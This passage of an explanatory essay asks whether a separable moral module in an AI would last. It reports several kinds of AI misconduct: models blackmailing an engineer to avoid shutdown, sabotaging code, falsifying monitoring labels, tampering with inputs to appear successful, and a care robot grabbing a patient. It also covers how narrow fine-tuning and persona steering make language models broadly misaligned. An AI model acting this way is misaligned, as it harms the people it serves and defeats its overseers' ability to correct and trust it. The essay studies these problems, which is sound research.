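This happens because a distant loss counts for little today. With γ at 0.9, losing 1 point of value 44 days from now counts as only about 0.01 points now, so an agent that is careless about 0.01 might accept a change that will lose a full point by then. The possible loss is about 0.1 points after 22 days, 1 after 44 days, and 10 after 66 days, which is all the value the robot could ever have provided. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly.

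Slightly wrong goals or beliefs about the world are less dangerous if the agent chooses perfectly. Its losses stay within a fixed limit because it sees no reason to make itself worse by its own nearly correct standards. A small error in the module's content might therefore stay small, while an agent that is slightly careless about changing itself could lose the module altogether.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would reach them, and they assume that no human steps in to correct the agent. But no real machine chooses perfectly, and a guarantee has to cover the worst cases too.

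### Losing values by accident

All these agents have a definite goal that they can consult, but a trained neural network may not. Its tendencies are spread over billions of connection strengths, with no separate record of its goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suspected that Claude's good behaviour in 2025 came from a tangle of mechanisms. Such a network might have nothing that could detect and resist a proposed change to its values. But it might also have no settled purpose that the moral part frustrates, so the argument that it will want to remove that part is weaker too.

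The more ordinary danger is that developers change a network's values while trying to improve something else. The proof doesn't cover this, because Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself. They also don't count adjustments made by standard learning algorithms as self-modification.

The care robot's weight on harm shows how such a loss might go unnoticed. In the pill example, force gained 4 points for the medicine and added 3 points of harm, so the robot uses force once the weight falls below 4/3. The weight starts at 2. Each month the makers train the robot to give medication on time, and the weight shrinks by 5%. After seven updates it is about 1.40, and the robot still waits. After the eighth it is about 1.33, just under the threshold, and the robot grabs her wrist. The robot would have passed a monthly test of this exact situation seven times in a row.

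Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training. The robot's makers could likewise include moral cases in every update, which would probably help a lot with those cases.

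Training can change values as well as erase skills, and researchers have measured such shifts in language models. The makers could lock the harm score against training, but then it would no longer match the robot's concepts as they change, as happened with the frozen predictor. So the makers need to be able to tell improvements in the module from damage to it, which requires knowing which values they want and testing for them after every update.

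### Would an AI build a successor that shares its values?

Even if nobody ever changes the module, a company might leave it out of its next robot because it slows the robot down, or because the engineer who understood it has left.

An AI that builds its own successor has a stronger interest in making sure the successor shares its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI considering building a smarter one faces the same alignment problem as humans do. He imagines a paperclip-making AI that creates a more powerful system to collect steel, which then dismantles the computers the paperclip AI runs on.

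Even an exact copy of a goal can conflict with the original if the goal refers to the machine that holds it. If the first machine gets credit only for the paperclips it makes, and its successor only for its own, the two are competitors. The care robot's harm score could fail in a similar way. If the score refers to "the person in my care", a new robot with an exact copy in another house would protect somebody else, and might take the old woman's nurse away to do it.

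Salib concludes that machines of roughly human ability will probably see the danger before they can solve it, and will prefer to wait. That would help good values persist, since a robot that cared about the woman would not risk her safety on a successor it couldn't vouch for. But the same caution would also protect bad values. The robot also may not get to decide, because a company could order the new model despite the old one's reluctance. Salib acknowledges that competition might push AIs to improve themselves even if none of them wanted to, though he thinks they could cooperate to resist the pressure more easily than people can.

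### Hall's community of honest machines

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall takes seriously the worry that an AI's conscience could disappear, but he expects a well-made one to last because it would be useful to the AI. He starts from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs that cooperated with cooperators did better than ones that cheated. AIs could cooperate this way more reliably than people, since they could keep track of far more partners and show each other their code, as open-source programmers do.

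The fishing villages make the argument concrete if AIs that inspect each other's code take their place. A pair that holds back still lands 3 tonnes each, a greedy pair 1 each, and a lone cheat 5. The honest ones hold back only if their partner looks honest too. If an inspection catches a cheat with probability *p* and never mistakes an honest AI for a cheat, a lone cheat in an honest community averages

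5(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 5 − 4*p*

while the others average 3. The cheat does worse whenever *p* is greater than one half, so even a mediocre inspection would be enough. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers who do something else can't outcompete it, and in this example honesty qualifies.

This is a good argument that machines might stay honest with one another, but it doesn't show that they would stay kind to us. Suppose looking after humans reduces each AI's average by 0.1 tonnes a year. An AI that stays honest with other machines but stops looking after humans averages 3 tonnes, while those that still look after humans average 2.9. It passes every inspection unless the other machines also care how it treats people. So the pressure that preserves honesty could slowly remove the part of the conscience that makes AIs look after us.

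Hall does offer a reason for AIs to keep dealing with us, the economic law of comparative advantage. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You still gain by specialising in widgets and swapping twelve of them for eight of Joe's doohickeys, because making the doohickeys yourself would take half an hour longer than making the widgets. But half an hour is worth only four widgets to you. If you could take over Joe's workshop and run a copy of yourself in it, the copy would make 64 widgets a day. The law doesn't show that trading is better than such a takeover, because it only compares trading with Joe to ignoring him.

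Hall himself acknowledges that AIs may differ in ability much more than humans do, and that an early lead could bring one of them more resources and a still bigger lead, which might remove the pressure to cooperate. He also expects corporate AIs to begin as aggressive and selfish. He suggests that AIs should start out nice and learn selfishness only if their situation demands it, but fierce competition might demand it. Hall had written earlier that machines left to themselves would eventually evolve consciences, after most of their societies had died off from fighting. He meant this as a reason to build consciences now, but it is also a reason not to count on evolution to maintain them, since we might be living in one of the societies that fail.

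Inspection is also a weak point, because Hall's machines can prove their honesty by showing their code, but a trained network's code is mostly a huge list of numbers. Researchers can find some moral concepts in those numbers, but can't yet use them to prove that the system will keep its promises. Better tools might let machines check each other, but Hall admits they might also start an arms race between deceivers and detectors.

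Hall also suggests starting with traits that an improving machine would never want to discard, which he calls invariants. He names love of knowledge, self-interest, a long planning horizon and the ability to guarantee one's trustworthiness. These would probably last, because they help with almost any goal. But kindness isn't on the list, and a long horizon can also make it worth giving up 1,400 points to disable a module. Hall says that rage couldn't serve as a binding threat in a self-improving AI, because the AI could edit it out. Guilt couldn't bind such an AI either, unless the AI wanted to keep feeling it. Hinton raised the same doubt about protective dispositions in machines that can rewrite themselves.

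### Arranging not to see

People can't edit their consciences, but they can avoid learning facts that would make them feel guilty. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked people to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the experimenters hid the stranger's payment, but people could reveal it for free by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click, which let them take the $6 without knowing whether doing so hurt the stranger.

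Hall thinks humans are very good at deceiving themselves, because the easiest way to tell a convincing lie is to believe it. He describes an experiment at Newcastle University, where a department's honesty box for coffee collected nearly three times as much money in weeks when the price list had a picture of eyes on it. He takes this as evidence of an honesty module that crude cues switch on and off. Later analyses found that pictures of eyes don't make people more generous in general, so the evidence for a switch is weak. The button experiment doesn't depend on it, though.

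A machine could do something similar without touching its module. If the care robot's harm score depends on what its camera and microphone pick up, the robot could lower the score by leaving the room before she starts to cry. Everitt and colleagues note that their proof doesn't rule this out. It shows that a realistic chess program won't change its goal of winning, but it might still tamper with the board so that it appears to have won.

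Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studied four kinds of agents with a "delusion box" that let them control their own inputs. The box undermined the agents that sought rewards, goals or accurate predictions. Only the fourth kind, which sought knowledge, behaved as intended. Presumably it had nothing to gain from the box, because inputs it wrote itself couldn't teach it anything.

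Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what happens in the world rather than by what a counter inside the machine records. If the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the woman is in pain, and pain has a harm score of 5, the expected harm is 1 whether or not the robot looks, and looking gives it a chance to help. A robot that scores only the harm it detects could lower its expected score from 1 to 0 by turning its camera to the wall.

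This remedy depends on the accuracy of the robot's beliefs. Most people who avoid an awkward fact come to believe that things are probably fine, and a learning system could pick up the same habit if its training rewards reassuring predictions. The module would then be intact, and the robot would have no wish to remove it, but the module would rarely receive the information that the woman was in pain.

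## Do today's language models contain anything like a moral module?

Today's language models have no component like the care robot's harm score, because each stage of training adjusts connection strengths all over the network. In the first stage, called pre-training, developers train the network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Then they train it on examples of good answers and reward it for behaving well.

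Language models still act as if they had values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that they absorb these from human text along with their knowledge, much as Railton would expect, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them. If so, changing a model's values should be about as hard as making it forget French. But in 2025 researchers accidentally discovered that a little training on one narrow topic can make a model behave badly on many others while still answering fluently. This suggests that something slightly like a module may form in these networks without anybody building it.

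### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it a little more on a small set of 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security hole. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

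The model didn't always give misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team counted them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48.

The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that said it was for a security course, and most of the broad misconduct disappeared. Since the code was nearly identical, the difference seems to come from what each set of examples implied about its author. A programmer who puts a security hole in a stranger's website without telling them probably has bad intentions, whereas a teacher who writes one on request is doing her job.

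*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes a survey in which experts failed to predict that training a model on bad code would make it behave badly on other subjects too. If the model's good conduct consisted of many separate habits, this training should only have made it a worse programmer. The wider effect suggests that the model's answers about code, money and politics all depend partly on something they share.

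### A villain among the features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what the different kinds of misconduct have in common. They first showed that training on code isn't the only way to cause it. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and the misconduct spread to other topics each time. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers to the same questions stayed well behaved.

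The team then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. As a network processes each word, it produces thousands of numbers called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder redescribes these numbers as a mixture of a few "features" out of a very large catalogue, here 2.1 million. Each feature is a pattern of activations, and researchers can often guess what it represents from the text that makes it most active. The team picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested whether each one affected the model's behaviour. To do this they added the pattern to the activations while the model was answering:

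new activations = old activations + α × pattern

A positive α turns the feature up and a negative α turns it down. Turning up any one of ten features made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning them down reduced misconduct in the badly trained copies.

The strongest of the ten is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. In a separate experiment, the team rewarded reasoning models for giving wrong advice, and some referred to a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

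Wang and colleagues suggest the following explanation. During pre-training, the network learns to imitate all sorts of people who appear in its training text. Training on bad advice then reinforces any change that makes bad advice more likely, and one easy change is to strengthen a character who already gives it. This also strengthens the character's other traits, such as approval of bank robbery.

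*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models whose weights are public. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

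Bad training also turns some features down. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, describes one that is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Turning it back up brought every misaligned copy of GPT-4o below 1% on the team's misalignment score, without making its answers incoherent. But turning down the best of these protective features in the original model often did little harm. So GPT-4o seems to have some features that drive bad conduct and others that restrain it.

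Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had found a simpler way to locate such patterns in 2025. They told a model to be evil and recorded its activations, then told it to be kind and recorded them again. The average difference between the two is what they call a persona vector:

persona vector = average activations when evil − average activations when kind

They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along these vectors, which could explain the broad misconduct. The method doesn't need a catalogue of features, but the researchers have to decide in advance which trait to look for.

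### One variable or several?

The best evidence that the shared thing exists before any bad training comes from Nadaf's experiments on one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences for medicine, finance, extreme sports and code overlapped hundreds of times more than random patterns would.

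Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while continuously removing this shared pattern from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern instead left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the pattern may not be a single switch for bad values. The model may have lost the ability to represent or imitate a reckless adviser at all, not just the adviser's bad values. When Nadaf removed the pattern after the bad training instead, only about a third of the misconduct went away.

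Researchers have also found shared parts at a finer scale. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each copy had 368 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, and the researchers ranked the heads that did most to push it towards misaligned activity. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings had been unrelated, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would have been less than one in 1,000.

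They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers made little difference. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, so these percentages are rough.

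All three copies had learned from people asking for advice, which may explain much of the overlap. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the patterns that different kinds of bad training produce, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. They also found that removing a pattern found in one model can make another model worse. When they removed the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers rose from about 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own pattern reduced them to 1.3%.

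Li and colleagues think emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model applies what it has learned to similar cases. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far the original model's activations for each were from its activations for the training examples. The greater the distance, the less misaligned the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. When they told models without this training to play an evil character, misaligned answers didn't decline as consistently with distance, so the badly trained models weren't just playing a villain.

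Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before the bad training predict where the misconduct will appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it brittle, and suggests that some of what researchers have measured may come from surface features of the data and how they scored the answers.

The misconduct also takes different forms. In Wang's experiments, turning up the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while turning up a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 kinds of training data and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could show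 very different mixes of these behaviours.

A model's honesty can even recover while other misalignment remains. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Pushing its activations towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, well above the 56.3% it had scored before that training. But at least 20% of its answers were still misaligned. If one variable controlled both honesty and the other behaviour, restoring honesty should have fixed the other problems too.

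Today's models seem to have a handful of broad, overlapping patterns, something like stock characters, that each affect conduct across many topics. These findings fit neither a single switch nor a collection of unrelated habits. The patterns fall well short of the separateness condition because they also have other functions. When Nadaf stopped training from changing the connections that carry the shared structure, the model also became much less likely to portray a competent bad character on request. A chatbot writing a convincing poisoner for a novelist is probably using some of the same machinery that bad training strengthens. Human morality looks similar, since the brain regions it depends on all seem to have other functions.

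### A switch or a weak point

This could encourage someone who wants a moral module, because if a few patterns affect conduct everywhere, developers could set them to "good" and monitor them. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on only about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%. So good conduct can spread as bad conduct does, although some kinds of misbehaviour didn't fully return to normal on a broader test.

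The patterns may also give early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test, which looks only at its answers.

The discouraging interpretation of the same facts is that one failure can damage every kind of good conduct at once. Suppose the care robot has ten kinds of good conduct, such as honesty about money and gentleness with patients, and that each software update has a 1% chance of spoiling each part that supports them (the figures are invented). If each kind of conduct has its own part and the failures are independent, an update has a 9.6% chance of spoiling at least one kind, but practically no chance of spoiling all ten. If all ten depend on one shared part, an update has a 1% chance of spoiling them all and otherwise spoils none.

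The average number of failures is the same in both designs. The shared part might well be better for a robot whose makers test it after every update, because a robot that goes bad in ten ways at once is easy to spot. For a machine too powerful to switch off, a 1% chance of total failure is much worse than a 9.6% chance of a minor failure such as slight rudeness.

The ease of the repair also counts against the persistence condition, because good conduct that 120 examples can restore is probably not firmly fixed in the model. More generally, later changes to a model can weaken the safeguards its developers trained into it.

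It is also unclear which setting of this switch would count as "good". The protective feature that OpenAI found is related to the model's usual role as an assistant, and turning it up makes answers sound like "clear, neutral, practical advice". An assistant that talks this way is evidently not playing a villain, but it could still explain to the old woman's nephew how to get power of attorney. The feature might keep the robot in a well-behaved role without helping it work out what good behaviour requires in a hard case.

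Pushing a model away from a bad character can also backfire. In an experiment Nadaf describes, Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona while it was learning from bad data, and its misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They think the training compensated for the steering, so the model overshot once the steering stopped. They ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result shows why setting the variable to "good" may be harder than finding it.

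### How far good training carries

Training on insecure code affected answers about almost everything, which raises the hope that good training would spread just as easily. Anthropic tested this on a problem its researchers had found in 2025, when models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the new training, the model used the unethical method 22% of the time.

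They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar scenarios, but the rate fell only to 15%. Next they produced examples in which the AI made the same choices but also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

The best training data looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled them. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader set of automated tests for misconduct.

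The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no new training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, most of which had nothing to do with blackmail. In one experiment, the documents and stories together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through a further round of training with rewards, which is at least modest evidence that such benefits can persist.

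Training on 6,000 samples of bad code affected a model's conduct widely, yet 10,000 examples of good conduct barely changed its behaviour in similar cases. One of several competing explanations, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about what kind of character it is supposed to be. Refusals are weak evidence, because both a decent character and one who only wanted to stay out of trouble would refuse to blackmail the engineer. The reasons given for refusing are better evidence. If the decent character is twice as likely to mention concern for the engineer's family, ten examples that mention it shift the odds in that character's favour by a factor of about 1,000.

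An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fits this idea. They trained models on documents about how the model was supposed to behave, then gave them identical training in good conduct. Models trained on different documents could learn different values from the same examples of good conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports that models whose pre-training included extra text about well-behaved AIs were better aligned than models that got only the later training. Most of the benefit came from text added in the last tenth of pre-training.

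A good character helps only when the model is using it. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. After the training on the constitution, models still answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently. According to the persona selection model, a theory from Anthropic researchers, later training selects and refines one of the characters a network has already learned. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it will explain everything the model does. A model could therefore contain a decent Claude character and still act like a scheming AI from science fiction in situations that resemble those stories.

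Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In July of that year, Anthropic described four case studies in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used in monitoring AI, or coached whistleblowers.

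Lindsey and Kutasov don't really contradict each other. Kutasov's first attempt generalised poorly. Similarly, training the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots almost eliminated blackmail, but the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Good values can carry over to new situations if developers choose the training well, but Lindsey's remark suggests that this still often fails to happen. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety, and that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic.

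This is also some of the best evidence available on whether developers can make a model care about values as well as know them. A model that had only learned the rules for one kind of dilemma wouldn't obviously do better on another kind, so the success of the advice training is a good sign, though it shows only what models do in tests.

### Building the separation in

If networks don't form a clean moral module on their own, designers could try to make them form one. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, a technique that lets developers choose where in a network a particular kind of learning happens. Alex Turner, a co-author, had previously argued that designers can't know in advance where a learning system will store a given concept. Gradient routing partly gets around that problem, because designers who have chosen where to put a concept don't have to find it afterwards.

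When a network makes a mistake in training, the training program works out how each connection should change to reduce the error. This is the gradient. Normally every connection then changes a little. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask that the developers choose for that kind of example:

new strength = old strength − step size × mask × gradient

A connection learns as usual if the mask is 1 and stays unchanged if it is 0. To keep knowledge about viruses in one part of the network, developers can set the mask to 1 in that part and 0 elsewhere whenever the training text is about viruses.

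The most developed version so far is GRAM, which *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes. It adds a small module to every layer of a network for each sensitive subject. When the network trains on biology text, it uses both its general connections and its biology module, but most of the learning happens in the module. Deleting the module later should therefore remove the network's knowledge of biology.

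The researchers first tested this on two million short children's stories sorted into 48 topics, such as aliens, and gave four of the topics their own modules. After they deleted a topic's module, the network performed almost exactly like one that had never been trained on those stories. They then trained a larger model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting a module removed a subject nearly as well as leaving it out of the training text, and the researchers couldn't easily restore the knowledge. The method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

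GRAM also works surprisingly well when some labels are missing. When half the text had no topic label, the researchers let all the modules learn from that half, and the relevant module still picked up most of the relevant material. In this setting, GRAM isolated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering did, because a filter misses any sensitive text that nobody has labelled.

Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model, and it warns that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Values seem likely to be among the hardest cases. Developers can collect virology papers, which made up about a quarter of one per cent of the text in the experiment, but it is much less clear which text teaches kindness. A novel about a divorce does, and a leaflet on bedsores or a recipe with a note about nut allergies might. If developers routed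 all of that into a moral module, the module would contain a large part of what the network has learned about people. If they routed only philosophy papers and codes of conduct, the module would contain plenty of moral theory but very little that applies to the old woman.

A moral module also has to affect what the robot does when nobody has raised a moral question, such as when it is working out the quickest way to get her into the bath. The virology module only has to be available to the rest of the network when a question about viruses comes up. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, and they list teaching such a model to follow instructions as an unsolved problem. Developers do most of their deliberate value training at that later stage, so nobody yet knows whether the modules would stay separate after it.

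Another possibility is to confine the bad values to one module and leave the good ones spread through the network. Cloud and colleagues did something like this on a very small scale, by training a simple simulated agent to handle different behaviours in separate modules. Developers of a language model might train it to represent bad characters in one module, then delete that module before release. But a care robot needs some understanding of bad characters to notice that a nephew is being unusually charming on the day his aunt is due to sign some papers. Nadaf's results suggest that the ability to represent a bad character is hard to separate from the tendency to act like one, at least with present methods.

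Even perfect confinement would have a drawback for good values. Roland and colleagues isolate dangerous knowledge so that a model's owners can easily remove it without harming the rest of the model. This is very useful for removing dangerous virology knowledge, but good values confined in the same way would be just as easy to remove, and the model would still be as good at everything else.
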